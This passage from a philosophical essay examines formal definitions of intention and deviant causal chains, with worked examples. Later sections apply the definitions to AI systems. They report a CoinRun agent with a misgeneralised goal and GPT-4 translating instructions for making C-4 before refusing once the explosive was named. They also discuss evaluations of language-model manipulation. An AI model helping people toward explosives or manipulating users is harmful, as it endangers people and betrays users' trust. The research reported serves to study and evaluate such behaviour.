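We can also calculate what would have happened if a variable had been different. We replace the equation that normally determines that variable with the value we are interested in, and leave the other equations unchanged. In the setting where the code is 4071, the lock opens if she enters 4071, and it would have stayed shut if she had entered 4072. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that statistical data are enough to predict one variable from another, but that we need a structural model, which contains the underlying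 deterministic relationships, to know how a particular case would have gone otherwise.

An actual cause is an event that produced an outcome in a particular case. We can usually identify one by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it, but this test fails when there is a backup. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own rock if she doesn't. Her throw shattered the bottle, even though it would have shattered without her throw. The definition they use, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, lets us hold other variables at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and suppose that Suzy didn't either, the bottle survives, so her throw was an actual cause. The definition also excludes anything unnecessary from the cause. If someone drops a lit cigarette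 and sneezes, and a fire starts, the cause is dropping the cigarette, not dropping it and sneezing.

### Intending an action

The woman at the lock doesn't know which setting she is in. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent an agent's beliefs by a probability for each setting she considers possible. They represent her preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete way that things could turn out. The expected utility of an action a is then

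EU(a) = Σ Pr(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum covers every setting s that she considers possible, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if she does a in that setting. If she is also unsure which equations are correct, the sum covers each combination of equations and setting.

According to their Definition 4.1, an agent intended action a if and only if:

1. she did a;
2. she had at least one other option;
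3. EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every option a′.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intended an act only if he had another option. Their reason is that we wouldn't say an epileptic intended to have a seizure, since he couldn't have done otherwise. They argue that Davidson's climber likewise didn't intend to let go of the rope, because he had no alternative when he did so. They say this is true even if he would have let go intentionally at that very moment had he not been upset, since in that case he would have had other options.

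For the nephew, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rely on expected utility instead. He thought the pedestrian was extremely unlikely to be his uncle, and he would rather not have run over a stranger. Hitting the pedestrian was therefore not his best option, so he didn't intend it. They say this case has been a problem for other notions of intention but is not one for theirs.

Both answers become less secure when we change the stories slightly, in ways Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't consider. Suppose we model the climber as having two options, holding on and letting go, and letting go has the higher expected utility. Suppose also that his nerves loosen his grip. He has let go, he had another option, and letting go was best, so Definition 4.1 implies that he intended to let go. The definition requires that he let go and that letting go was best, but not that he let go because it was best. Davidson's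 argument about the driver who raises his arm relied on the same distinction.

The omission comes from the models, in which a background variable determines the agent's action. We use her beliefs and preferences to rank her options, but they are not variables in the model, so no equation connects them to what she does. The model therefore can't distinguish a climber who loses his grip because his desire unnerves him from one who decides to let go and does.

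Now suppose the nephew recognises his uncle just as the car begins to skid. He is almost certain whom he is about to hit, and he wants his uncle dead. If we model his options as hitting and missing, hitting is the better one, and Definition 4.1 implies that he intended it, although his hands are jerking at the wheel as before. The appeal to his beliefs explains why the coincidence in Chisholm's story matters, but it does not address the role of his agitation.

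Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could naturally reply that the nephew in the skidding car has only one option, like the climber. But we need a reason for leaving the other option out of the model. The climber had been holding the rope until a moment earlier. We leave out holding on because we have already judged that he has lost control of his hand, so applying Definition 4.1 just repeats that judgment. The modeller must already know what it is to have control, which is what theories of guidance and sensitivity tried to explain.

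Removing options also gives the wrong answer about people who act deliberately when they have no alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss someone who acts because there is a gun to his head. If the model includes sacrificing his life as an option, they say, he intended what he did, and if it doesn't, he didn't. But a cashier who counts out money for an armed robber surely intends to hand it over, whether or not we regard getting shot as one of her options. Her lack of a reasonable alternative may excuse her, but she still acts deliberately, unlike someone having a seizure.

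Frankfurt's 1969 example makes the difficulty sharper. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and will persuade Jones to shoot Smith if Jones doesn't poison him first. Jones can still choose whether to use the poison, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can say that he intended to use it. Suppose instead that Black can force Jones to use the poison if Jones wavers. Jones never wavers, and poisons Smith for his own reasons. Poisoning Smith was the only thing Jones could have done, so Definition 4.1 implies that he didn't intend it.

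We could instead count the options that an agent believes he has. Jones knows nothing about Black, so he would have two options and his poisoning of Smith would be intended. But the climber presumably believed, until his hand slipped, that he could hold on. He would also have two options, and we would again have to say that he intended to let go.

The requirement that the action be best can also exclude intentional actions. A smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking that she would be better off without it acts intentionally, yet she isn't choosing the option she thinks best. We can avoid this result by inferring her utilities from what she does instead of from what she thinks best, but then the requirement excludes much less. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, similarly objects that utility maximisation is a strong assumption, since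 agents' rationality may be limited.

### Intending an outcome

People often intend an action without intending everything that results from it. To test whether an agent intends a particular result of her action, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suppose that the result would happen anyway and ask whether she would still have enough reason to act. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't bother with the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if it couldn't affect Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

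This simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead. He would then plant the bomb to kill Sibella even if Rufus's death were already settled, and to kill Rufus even if Sibella's were, so the test implies that he intended to kill neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by treating several results as settled at once. They also compare the action only with a reference set of alternatives, written REF(a), which needn't include everything the agent could do instead.

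Let EU(a′, O as under a) be the expected utility of doing a′ if the variables in O nevertheless took, in each setting, the values that a would have given them. By Definition 4.4, an agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if and only if some set O′, which includes all of O, meets two conditions:

1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ as under a) for at least one a′ in REF(a);
2. EU(a) > EU(a′, O* as under a) for every a′ in REF(a) and every set O* that leaves out part of O′.

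In other words, settling everything in O′ would make some alternative at least as good as a, but settling only part of it would not. If Louis wants both victims dead, O′ has to contain both deaths, so he intends to affect both. If he cares only about Rufus, settling Rufus's death is enough, so O′ can't include Sibella's.

The choice of reference set can change which outcomes the definition counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and clinic he supports at 1. One programme would support five schools and four clinics, and another would support two schools and five clinics. Either costs 1 to run, so the first is worth 8 to him and the second 6. He chooses the first, and intuitively he intends to help both schools and clinics. Suppose the reference set includes the second programme. If his five schools were guaranteed support whatever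 he did, he would switch to the second programme, because he would then have five clinics as well, for a total of 9. The definition therefore implies that he intends to affect only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he would lose his reason to act only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed support, so the definition implies that he intends to affect both.

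Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reference set should usually contain a default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which model is right. Ashton also worries that the definition requires utilities for combinations of events that make no sense. To apply it to a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance, we may have to say how much he would value a payout if there had been no explosion.

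An agent can also intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend that. Definition 4.8 therefore adds two conditions. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if and only if:

1. she intends to affect O by doing a;
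2. she thinks that doing a might result in O = o;
3. of all the values that she thinks O might take as a result of a, none has a higher expected utility than o.

The original paper misprints the formula for the last condition, with the same value on both sides, and Ashton gives the corrected version.

Definition 4.8 does not require the outcome to occur. Ashton approves, because the law punishes failed attempts and because an agent that is supposed to avoid certain intentions must be able to identify them while it is still planning.

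The outcome needn't be likely either. If we compare guessing with doing nothing, the woman who enters 4071 intends to open the lock as long as opening it is worth more than ten thousand times the effort of entering a code. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a surgeon intends to cure a patient who has a 30 per cent chance of complete remission, and they suggest that "hopes" is often the better word. But Ashton points out that the legal definition of direct intention doesn't treat unlikely outcomes as less intentional than nearly certain ones, and the woman at the lock clearly intended to open it.

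### The stampede in numbers

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't discuss the gunman and the wild pigs, but their definitions apply to him easily. Let him have two options, shooting and not shooting. A background variable determines how a shot would go, and he gives its three values these probabilities:

- the bullet hits the victim and kills him: 0.6;
- the bullet misses, but the noise stampedes the pigs, which trample the victim to death: 0.01;
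- the bullet misses and nothing else happens: 0.39.

The victim survives if the gunman doesn't shoot. His death is worth 1 to the gunman, and shooting costs 0.1.

The expected utility of shooting is 0.6 + 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.51, and that of not shooting is 0. He shoots, so by Definition 4.1 he intended to. Now suppose the victim's fate were already fixed at whatever it would be if the gunman shot. The victim would then die with probability 0.61 even if the gunman did nothing. Not shooting would be worth 0.61, which is better than 0.51 because it avoids the 0.1 disutility of shooting. The gunman therefore intends to affect whether the victim lives or dies. Since he prefers the death, Definition 4.8 implies that he intends it.

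If the pigs then kill the victim, the shot is an actual cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the gunman hadn't fired. So the gunman intended both the shot and the death, and caused the death by shooting. The same would be true if the bullet had gone through the victim's heart. The definitions don't take into account whether the victim died in the way the gunman planned.

A gunman who has never thought about pigs would give the stampede a probability of 0. If we add the stampede's 0.01 to the probability of a plain miss, shooting is worth 0.5 and all the answers stay the same.

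The definitions do provide some material for a comparison, however. If it were settled only whether the bullet hits the victim, not shooting would be worth 0.6, which is more than 0.51, so the gunman intends to hit him. If it were settled only whether the pigs trample the victim, not shooting would be worth 0.01, far less than 0.51. Since settling the hit is enough without also settling the stampede, the gunman doesn't intend the stampede. We could add a requirement that an intended outcome come about through events that the agent also intended, and the gunman would fail it.

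This would be a formal version of plan matching, and it would depend heavily on which events the model represented separately. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends it to hit him but does not intend his death, whereas she does intend his death if a single variable covers both.

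The requirement would also be sensitive to the cost of a bullet. Suppose shooting costs 0.005 instead of 0.1, so that it is worth 0.605. Settling the hit alone would make not shooting worth only 0.6, so the gunman would still shoot. We would have to settle the stampede too, and Definitions 4.4 and 4.8 would then imply that he intends it. This makes some sense, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fatal stampede would now be worth more to him than the bullet costs. But a cheaper bullet shouldn't turn an accident that he would welcome into part of his plan.

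The same calculation undermines the treatment of the nephew. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take his action to be running over the pedestrian, but in their version of the story he is on his way to his uncle's house to carry out his plan, so his action could equally be setting out. Suppose he thinks that going there gives him a 0.8 chance of killing his uncle, and that the death is worth 1 to him and the journey -0.1. Setting out is then worth 0.7. If it were already settled whether his uncle dies, staying at home would be worth more, 0.8, so he intends his uncle's death by setting out. Setting out is also an actual cause of the death, since his uncle would have survived if the nephew had stayed at home, which puts the nephew in the same position as the gunman.

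### Looking forward and looking back

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner were defining what it is to intend an outcome, not what it is to bring one about intentionally. The gunman did intend the death, so it would be unfair to conclude that Definition 4.8 is wrong about the stampede.

They explain that judgments of moral responsibility combine prospective judgments, about how things stood before the agent acted, with retrospective judgments, about what actually happened. Whether an agent intends an outcome is a prospective matter, while whether her action was an actual cause of it is a retrospective one.

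Their measure of blameworthiness is also forward-looking. They compare the probability of a bad outcome under the agent's action with its probability under each alternative, and make an allowance if the alternative would have been more burdensome for her. The gunman's alternative was less burdensome, so his degree of blameworthiness is 0.61 − 0 = 0.61, whether the victim is shot, trampled or unharmed. For blameworthiness, the probabilities needn't be the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think we should use the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

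They cite experiments that the psychologist Fiery Cushman published in 2008 as evidence that people make a similar distinction. Judgments of how wrong an act was depended largely on the agent's state of mind, while judgments of whether to punish her also depended on what she had caused. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect an autonomous agent that uses their definitions to concentrate on the forward-looking ones, especially blameworthiness. This makes sense because an agent deciding what to do can't yet know what its action will cause.

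The distinction doesn't solve the problem with Definition 4.1, though. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner classify the definition as backward-looking, because nobody can have intended an action that she didn't perform, and they introduce it as a way of saying that an action was not accidental. But whether the climber released the rope accidentally depends on why he let go, and the definition's only condition on what actually happened is that he did let go.

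Judging whether the gunman killed his victim intentionally also requires considering both what he intended and how the death came about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how intention and blameworthiness should combine in a judgment of moral responsibility, and they don't define bringing about an outcome intentionally. Quillien and German have proposed a definition of that notion based on desire. The most obvious definition using Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's concepts would require that the agent intended the outcome and that her action was an actual cause of it. The gunman meets both requirements when the pigs trample his victim, so this definition needs the words "in the right way" as much as the causal theory did.

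## Ward and colleagues' definition: intention relative to the agent's model of the world

People sometimes get what they are trying to get even though their efforts made no difference. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of a spy who signals to enemy submarines to lure them into a minefield. Sometimes a submarine doesn't receive the signal and picks a direction at random. If it happens to enter the minefield, the spy has got the result she intended, but she didn't intentionally cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can't express this difference, because it identifies the results an agent intends without regard to the circumstances in which they occur.

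Ward and colleagues revise the definition to account for those circumstances. They want to apply it to language models and to reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. They say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from intentional action. But they also describe agents as "intentionally causing" outcomes in particular circumstances, and their verdict on the spy depends on what produced the outcome, so it seems fair to ask how the definition deals with deviant causal chains. Their proposal is one of several. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that mentions it, says that a well-known textbook called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell", and that researchers still haven't agreed on a definition.

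### Fixing an outcome in chosen settings

Ward and colleagues keep Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's basic test: suppose that an outcome would happen anyway, and see whether the agent would still have enough reason to act. But they compare policies instead of single actions, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe. They also allow us to fix an outcome in some settings while leaving it alone in others, which they call a contextual intervention.

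Suppose an agent follows policy π, and we want to know whether it intentionally causes the value that a variable O takes in setting e. For a single variable, their Definition 6 works as follows:

1. Choose a set of settings w that includes e.
2. Suppose that in every setting in w, O would take the value it has under π, whatever the agent did. In all other settings, O depends on the agent's policy as usual.
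3. Check whether some policy π̂ in the reference set is now at least as good as π, so that EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, O as under π in w).
4. Check that this would no longer be true if we removed any settings from w.

If some set w passes both checks, the agent intentionally causes the outcome in setting e. When an agent has several reasons for acting, the definition may require fixing several variables at once, each with its own set of settings. It doesn't allow unnecessary variables or settings.

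Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with an algorithm that recommends videos. It gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user watches comedy or drama, depending on which she prefers, but she will watch addictive videos whatever her preference. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching.

Suppose the user wants comedy with probability 0.4, wants drama with probability 0.4, and falls asleep with probability 0.2. Always showing addictive videos is worth 1, while always showing comedy is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If we fix the outcome "watches" in the drama setting, always showing comedy is also worth 1, so addictive videos are no longer better. Fixing the outcome in the sleep setting too would add nothing, because a sleeping user "watches" under either policy. The algorithm therefore intentionally causes her to watch when she wants drama,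 but not when she is asleep. Comparing it with always showing drama shows in the same way that it intentionally causes her to watch when she wants comedy.

The choice of reference set still matters. The algorithm could also match its videos to the user's taste, which is worth 1 as well. If this were the only policy in the reference set, it would be as good as the addictive policy before we fixed anything, and Definition 6 would imply that the addictive policy doesn't intentionally cause the user to watch in any setting.

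Ward and colleagues argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the wrong answers about the sleeping user. The definition counts a result as intended only if no other possible result is better for the agent. Suppose the algorithm gains more from a user who falls asleep than from one who watches awake, perhaps because the app runs all night. The definition then implies that the algorithm intends her to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend her to watch awake, even though it chose its policy for that purpose. This is a good objection, but it requires treating watching asleep as a separate and better result. If "watches" covers both, the definition correctly implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch, though it doesn't show that the algorithm deserves no credit for the hours when she was asleep.

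### Causes in the agent's own model

The answer about the sleeping user follows from a more general result. According to Theorem 7, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective model. To see why, suppose the alternative policy led to the same outcome in setting e. Fixing the outcome in e would then make no difference to how good the alternative is, so we could remove e from the set w. But under Definition 6, w can't contain a setting we could remove. The alternative must therefore lead to a different outcome in e, so the outcome depended on the agent's decision.

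The theorem applies only to the agent's model, which may be wrong. Suppose the gunman's bullet hits his victim in the chest, but a second gunman had killed the man a moment before. In the first gunman's model, the bullet kills the man, so by Definition 6 he intentionally causes the death, even though his shot did not actually cause it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which uses Ward's account of intent to exclude accidental misleading from its definition of deception, states a similar theorem without the restriction to the agent's model. The restriction matters to anyone who wants to infer from an agent's intention that it actually caused harm.

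Even without the restriction, Theorem 7 wouldn't exclude the stampede, because the gunman's shot is an actual cause of the death, though through a deviant chain. The theorem rules out crediting an agent with a result that would have happened anyway, as in the spy's case.

Ward and colleagues also use the subjective model to explain Chisholm's nephew. In the nephew's model, his uncle and the pedestrian are two people. His driving affects whether the pedestrian dies, but he only cares whether his uncle dies. In the objective model, which represents the world as it is, they are the same man. Ward and colleagues judge the nephew's intentions by his subjective model, so they conclude that he didn't intentionally cause his uncle's death or the pedestrian's by running the man over.

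This improves on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment in one respect. Their definition can't distinguish the accident from a successful murder if we take the nephew's action to be setting out for his uncle's house. With Definition 6, we can add that he expected to kill his uncle at the house. If his model doesn't include meeting his uncle on the road, it doesn't predict a death in the setting where he has an accident, so under Definition 6 he doesn't intentionally cause one there.

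But Definition 6, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, doesn't explain why the nephew's nerves matter. It starts from the agent's policy and gives no criterion for what makes a movement part of a policy, so it doesn't determine whether to represent the nephew's swerve, or the climber's slackening grip, as a decision.

### Freak results and failed attempts

Ward and colleagues check their definition against conditions that Ashton (2021) proposed in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. Ashton took twelve conditions mostly from English and American criminal law, and Ward and colleagues discuss seven of them. Three of the conditions concern luck.

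The first is that agents can intend only results that they foresee. Ashton says that this rules out "accidental or freakish results" that the agent caused but couldn't have predicted. Whether it rules out the stampede depends on how we describe the result. The gunman foresaw that his victim would die, but not that pigs would trample him. Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the agent had an alternative, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that the action could cause it, and either aimed at it or chose an action more likely to cause it than some alternative. The definition doesn't mention how the action leads to the result, and the gunman meets all its requirements with respect to the death. Ashton also deliberately leaves out the legal rule that a later intervening act can break the link between an act and its consequences, saying that it is hard to express in a causal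 framework.

Another condition is that an intended result needn't be likely. Ashton takes an example from Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler, in which an assassin fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits and kills his target, he still intended to, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Definition 6 gives this result. It also implies that the woman at the combination lock intentionally causes it to open, provided that trying is worth the effort. If the lock were guaranteed to open in the one setting where her code is right, she would have no reason to enter the code.

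The last of the three is that intent must not depend on success. Ashton cites the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, under which someone can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime, such as murdering a person who is already dead. Ward and colleagues say their definition satisfies this condition because intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality. This is true if we only ask whether the gunman intentionally causes the death in some setting. But Definition 6 applies to particular settings. In a setting where his shot misses and nothing else happens, his victim survives, so he doesn't intentionally cause a death.

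So the definition can give two different answers. An agent intends an outcome if it intentionally causes that outcome in at least one setting of its model, whether or not the outcome comes about. If the agent intentionally causes the outcome in the setting that actually occurs, it has apparently done something more. The stampede example challenges this second answer.

### The stampede in the gunman's model

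Ward and colleagues don't discuss the stampede, but we can apply Definition 6 to it with the numbers from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's case. The bullet kills with probability 0.6, the pigs kill with probability 0.01, the death adds 1 to the gunman's utility, and shooting usually lowers it by 0.1. The reference set contains only the option of not shooting. The result depends on how the gunman represents the world.

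Suppose he has never thought about pigs. In his model, the bullet either hits and kills or misses and does nothing. When the pigs trample his victim, the bullet has missed, and in that setting his model predicts no death. Definition 6 therefore implies that he doesn't intentionally cause the death. This is the right answer, and the reason is plausible, since he had no idea a miss could kill.

Now suppose his model is cruder and contains only his shot and the death, with a background variable that determines whether the shot is fatal. He hasn't considered how it might be fatal, so the stampede is just one way for the fatal setting to occur. Fixing the death in that setting makes not shooting worth at least 0.6, which is more than shooting is worth. By the definition, he then intentionally causes the death, even though a stampede brings it about. The same is true of the nephew if he thinks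 only that setting out will probably lead to his uncle's death. Ward and colleagues' answer about the nephew therefore depends on his model being fairly detailed.

Finally, suppose the gunman knows about the pigs and gives the stampede a probability of 0.01, although he is relying on his aim. We might expect one answer here, but there are several:

| Fatal settings in his model | Cost of shooting | Value of shooting | Smallest sets that are enough | Does he intentionally cause the death in the stampede? |
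|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hit (0.6) and the stampede (0.01) | 0.1 | 0.51 | The hit alone (0.6) | No |
| One hit (0.6) and the stampede (0.01) | 0.005 | 0.605 | The hit and the stampede (0.61) | Yes |
| Sixty hits (0.01 each) and the stampede (0.01) | 0.1 | 0.51 | Any 51 of the 61 settings (0.51) | Yes |

The first two cases work much as they did under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Fixing the hit is enough when shooting lowers his utility by 0.1, but not when it lowers it by 0.005. In the third case, his model divides the hits into sixty equally likely settings, perhaps according to where the bullet strikes. Fifty hits and the stampede together make not shooting worth 0.51, which is just enough. Removing any one of these settings would make it worth only 0.5. Since the stampede belongs to at least one set that passes both checks, he intentionally causes the death when the pigs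 kill his victim.

In all three cases, a set of fatal settings is enough whenever the settings we leave out have a combined probability no greater than the penalty for shooting, because shooting is worth the total probability of death minus that penalty. When the penalty is 0.1, we can leave out the stampede, but not a single hit with a probability of 0.6. When the penalty is 0.005, we can't leave out anything. When there are sixty hits, we can leave out ten settings, all of which can be hits.

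The rule refers only to costs and probabilities, which have nothing to do with whether the causal route is deviant. The definition also gives the same wrong result for normal killings. Suppose there are no pigs, and the gunman's model distinguishes a fatal shot to the chest, with probability 0.59, from a fatal shot to the neck, with probability 0.01. If shooting costs 0.1, it is worth 0.5, and fixing the death in the chest setting is enough. Definition 6 then implies that if the bullet goes through the victim's neck, the gunman doesn't intentionally cause his death. This also conflicts with the spirit of Ashton's condition about unlikely results. Under the definition, an unlikely success counts as intentional when it was the agent's only chance, but may not when the agent also had a better one.

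Ward and colleagues require the smallest possible set of settings to exclude results that the agent got at random, such as the sleeping user. A fairly natural repair would be to exclude these by requiring only that the outcome in setting e would have been different under the alternative policy. Fixing the death in every fatal setting could then show that he intends it, but it would not determine which deaths count. The cost of a bullet and the number of hits would no longer affect the answer.

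But this repair would give the wrong answer about the stampede whenever the gunman's model includes it. The man would have lived if the gunman hadn't fired, so the gunman would count as causing the death intentionally, even if he was relying entirely on his aim. To exclude such cases, we would have to compare how the death happened with how he planned it, and a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities doesn't contain his plan. Someone who fires in the hope of startling the pigs may assign the same probabilities as someone who merely knows that the shot could startle them.

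The graph of the model doesn't help either. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. They use this to connect intention with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans. In the gunman's explicit model, one path leads from the shot through the stampede to the death he wants, and another leads there through the bullet hitting the victim. The graph shows that the pigs could be a means to his end, but not that he was using them as one.

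### Inferring intentions from behaviour

If intention depends so heavily on the agent's model, we need a way to find out what that model is, and some artificial agents may not have one. A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns which actions tend to bring reward without representing what those actions lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether such an agent could satisfy Antony Duff's legal definition of intention, which requires someone to want a result, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that have brought reward, which somewhat resembles acting on a belief. But the paper concedes that this may be "stretching belief too far", since the agent doesn't know whether its action could bring about the result.

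Ward and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a second definition, which refers only to behaviour. Under Definition 13, a system behaviourally intends an outcome if it would adopt a different policy when that outcome was guaranteed in certain settings. As before, the outcomes and settings must include only those needed to produce the change. An observer can in principle test this by changing the system's environment, without knowing its utilities. In the conference version, the behavioural definition is Definition 8 and the theorem about actual causes is Theorem 10, but Definition 6 has the same number.

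Theorem 14 connects the two definitions under two assumptions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximises its expected utility however we change its environment, and it must choose its original policy over the alternative only when the original is strictly better. Guaranteeing the outcomes that a policy would have produced anyway doesn't change how good that policy is. So if an optimal system switches, the alternative must have become at least as good as the original, as Definition 6 requires. If the two are equally good, an optimal system could stay or switch, but the second assumption ensures that it switches.

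Robust optimality is a demanding assumption, and neither the nephew nor the gunman who has never thought about pigs satisfies it. A robustly optimal driver in the nephew's position would respond in the best way to his uncle's presence on the road. The two definitions are therefore guaranteed to agree about agents who understand their environment, but many standard examples of deviance depend on something the agent doesn't know.

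Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to two kinds of system that are now several years old. The first was an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere in 2022, the agent went to the end of the level and ignored the coin, even when the coin was directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change what the agent did, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change its route to collect them.

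The first agent had reached the coin in training only because the coin lay at the end of the level, where the agent was heading. It was an accident that the two places were the same, but the agent could succeed on one level after another, so its success didn't depend on the kind of luck that opened the combination lock. If Ward and colleagues are right that the agent never intended to get the coin, it succeeded by accident only at what its designers wanted.

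The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion than theirs. Definition 13 allows for an agent that wants the coin along with something else, and Ward and colleagues admit that checking every combination of outcomes isn't feasible. They can conclude that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself for the agent to go to the end of the level. The agent's behaviour when the coin was elsewhere, though, makes it unlikely that the coin was any part of its reason.

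### The translation that GPT-4 refused

The other system was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Ward and colleagues guaranteed an outcome by adding it to the prompt and looked for a meaningful change in the reply. In one demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. This is fairly good evidence because the apple case shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to the name of a fruit.

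In another demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did so. When the user repeated the request but added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, Definition 13 implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since it refused to translate the instructions when he already knew.

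Ward and colleagues offer two readings of this result. On the first, GPT-4 didn't recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as the nephew didn't know whom he was about to hit. It therefore didn't intentionally teach anyone to make C-4, and the definition gives the wrong answer because the observer has misidentified GPT-4's model of the situation. On the second, GPT-4 knew what it was translating, but the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intentionally taught the user to make the explosive.

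The second reading doesn't seem to support that conclusion. If the extra sentence changed GPT-4's priorities, we can't tell from the refusal why it translated before the change. A system may translate to be helpful, knowing that the user will learn something dangerous but not aiming to teach him that, like the gardener who pumps poisoned water to earn his pay. Such a system would still have its reason to translate if the user were guaranteed to know already how to make C-4, as long as the guarantee didn't also change its priorities. So on either reading, the change in behaviour is poor evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

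### Later tests of language models

More recent experiments suggest that the problem of interpreting such changes is general. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid, added a sentence claiming that its second choice was the correct move, and then made it choose. They looked at 201 cases in which the model had originally made a different move. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases.

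The added sentence only asserted something about the correct move, in the middle of the model's own reasoning, and didn't guarantee any outcome. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test what happens when a user adds a sentence to a prompt, but it shows that one sentence can change what a model does. An observer who wants to use a change as evidence of intention should therefore compare the sentence that guarantees the outcome with similar sentences that don't, as Ward and colleagues did with the apple but not with the translation. The grid experiment included such a comparison, with a neutral sentence that named no move.

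A related difficulty arises in evaluations of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model's conversations change people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with a static flip card, and separately measures how inclined the model is to behave manipulatively. This separates success from tendency, in line with Ashton's condition about success. But a model that uses manipulative tactics may not be using them to change the particular belief that changed. To apply Definition 13, researchers would also have to test whether the model stops using the tactics when the person already holds that belief.

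*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent parallel to Ward and colleagues' test. An agent based on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, had to find its way across a grid. When a locked door blocked the route and the agent needed a key, it picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it did so in only 17 per cent of runs. Removing the door guarantees that the agent can get through without the key, so the drop is good evidence that it usually collected the key in order to get through.

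The remaining 17 per cent need another explanation. When the door was gone, three-quarters of the agent's wrong moves took it towards the key, so the key seems to have attracted it even when it was useless. The agent was presumably also attracted to the key when there was a door. In any single run with a door, it may therefore have picked up the key because it needed it, because the key attracted it, or both. The agent resembles Davidson's poisoner, who has two reasons to poison Charles. The difference between 100 and 17 per cent describes the agent's behaviour over many runs, but we can't infer from it why the agent picked up the key in a particular run.

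Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour isn't enough to establish an agent's goals, partly because an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. So they also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the grid. From these they recovered a rough map that preserved the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and they found that the agent's moves broadly fitted the map. We need this kind of evidence to apply Definition 6, because it concerns how the agent represents its situation. But for an agent in the gunman's position, we would also need to know whether it distinguishes a hit from a stampede, and how many kinds of hit it distinguishes.

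## What ordinary judgments of "intentionally" respond to

Nearly every argument about deviant chains starts from a judgment about a case, and philosophers have mostly relied on their own judgments. Since the 1990s, psychologists and experimental philosophers have also collected other people's. They have found that people are often less willing to call a success intentional when it came about strangely or by luck, but researchers disagree about why.

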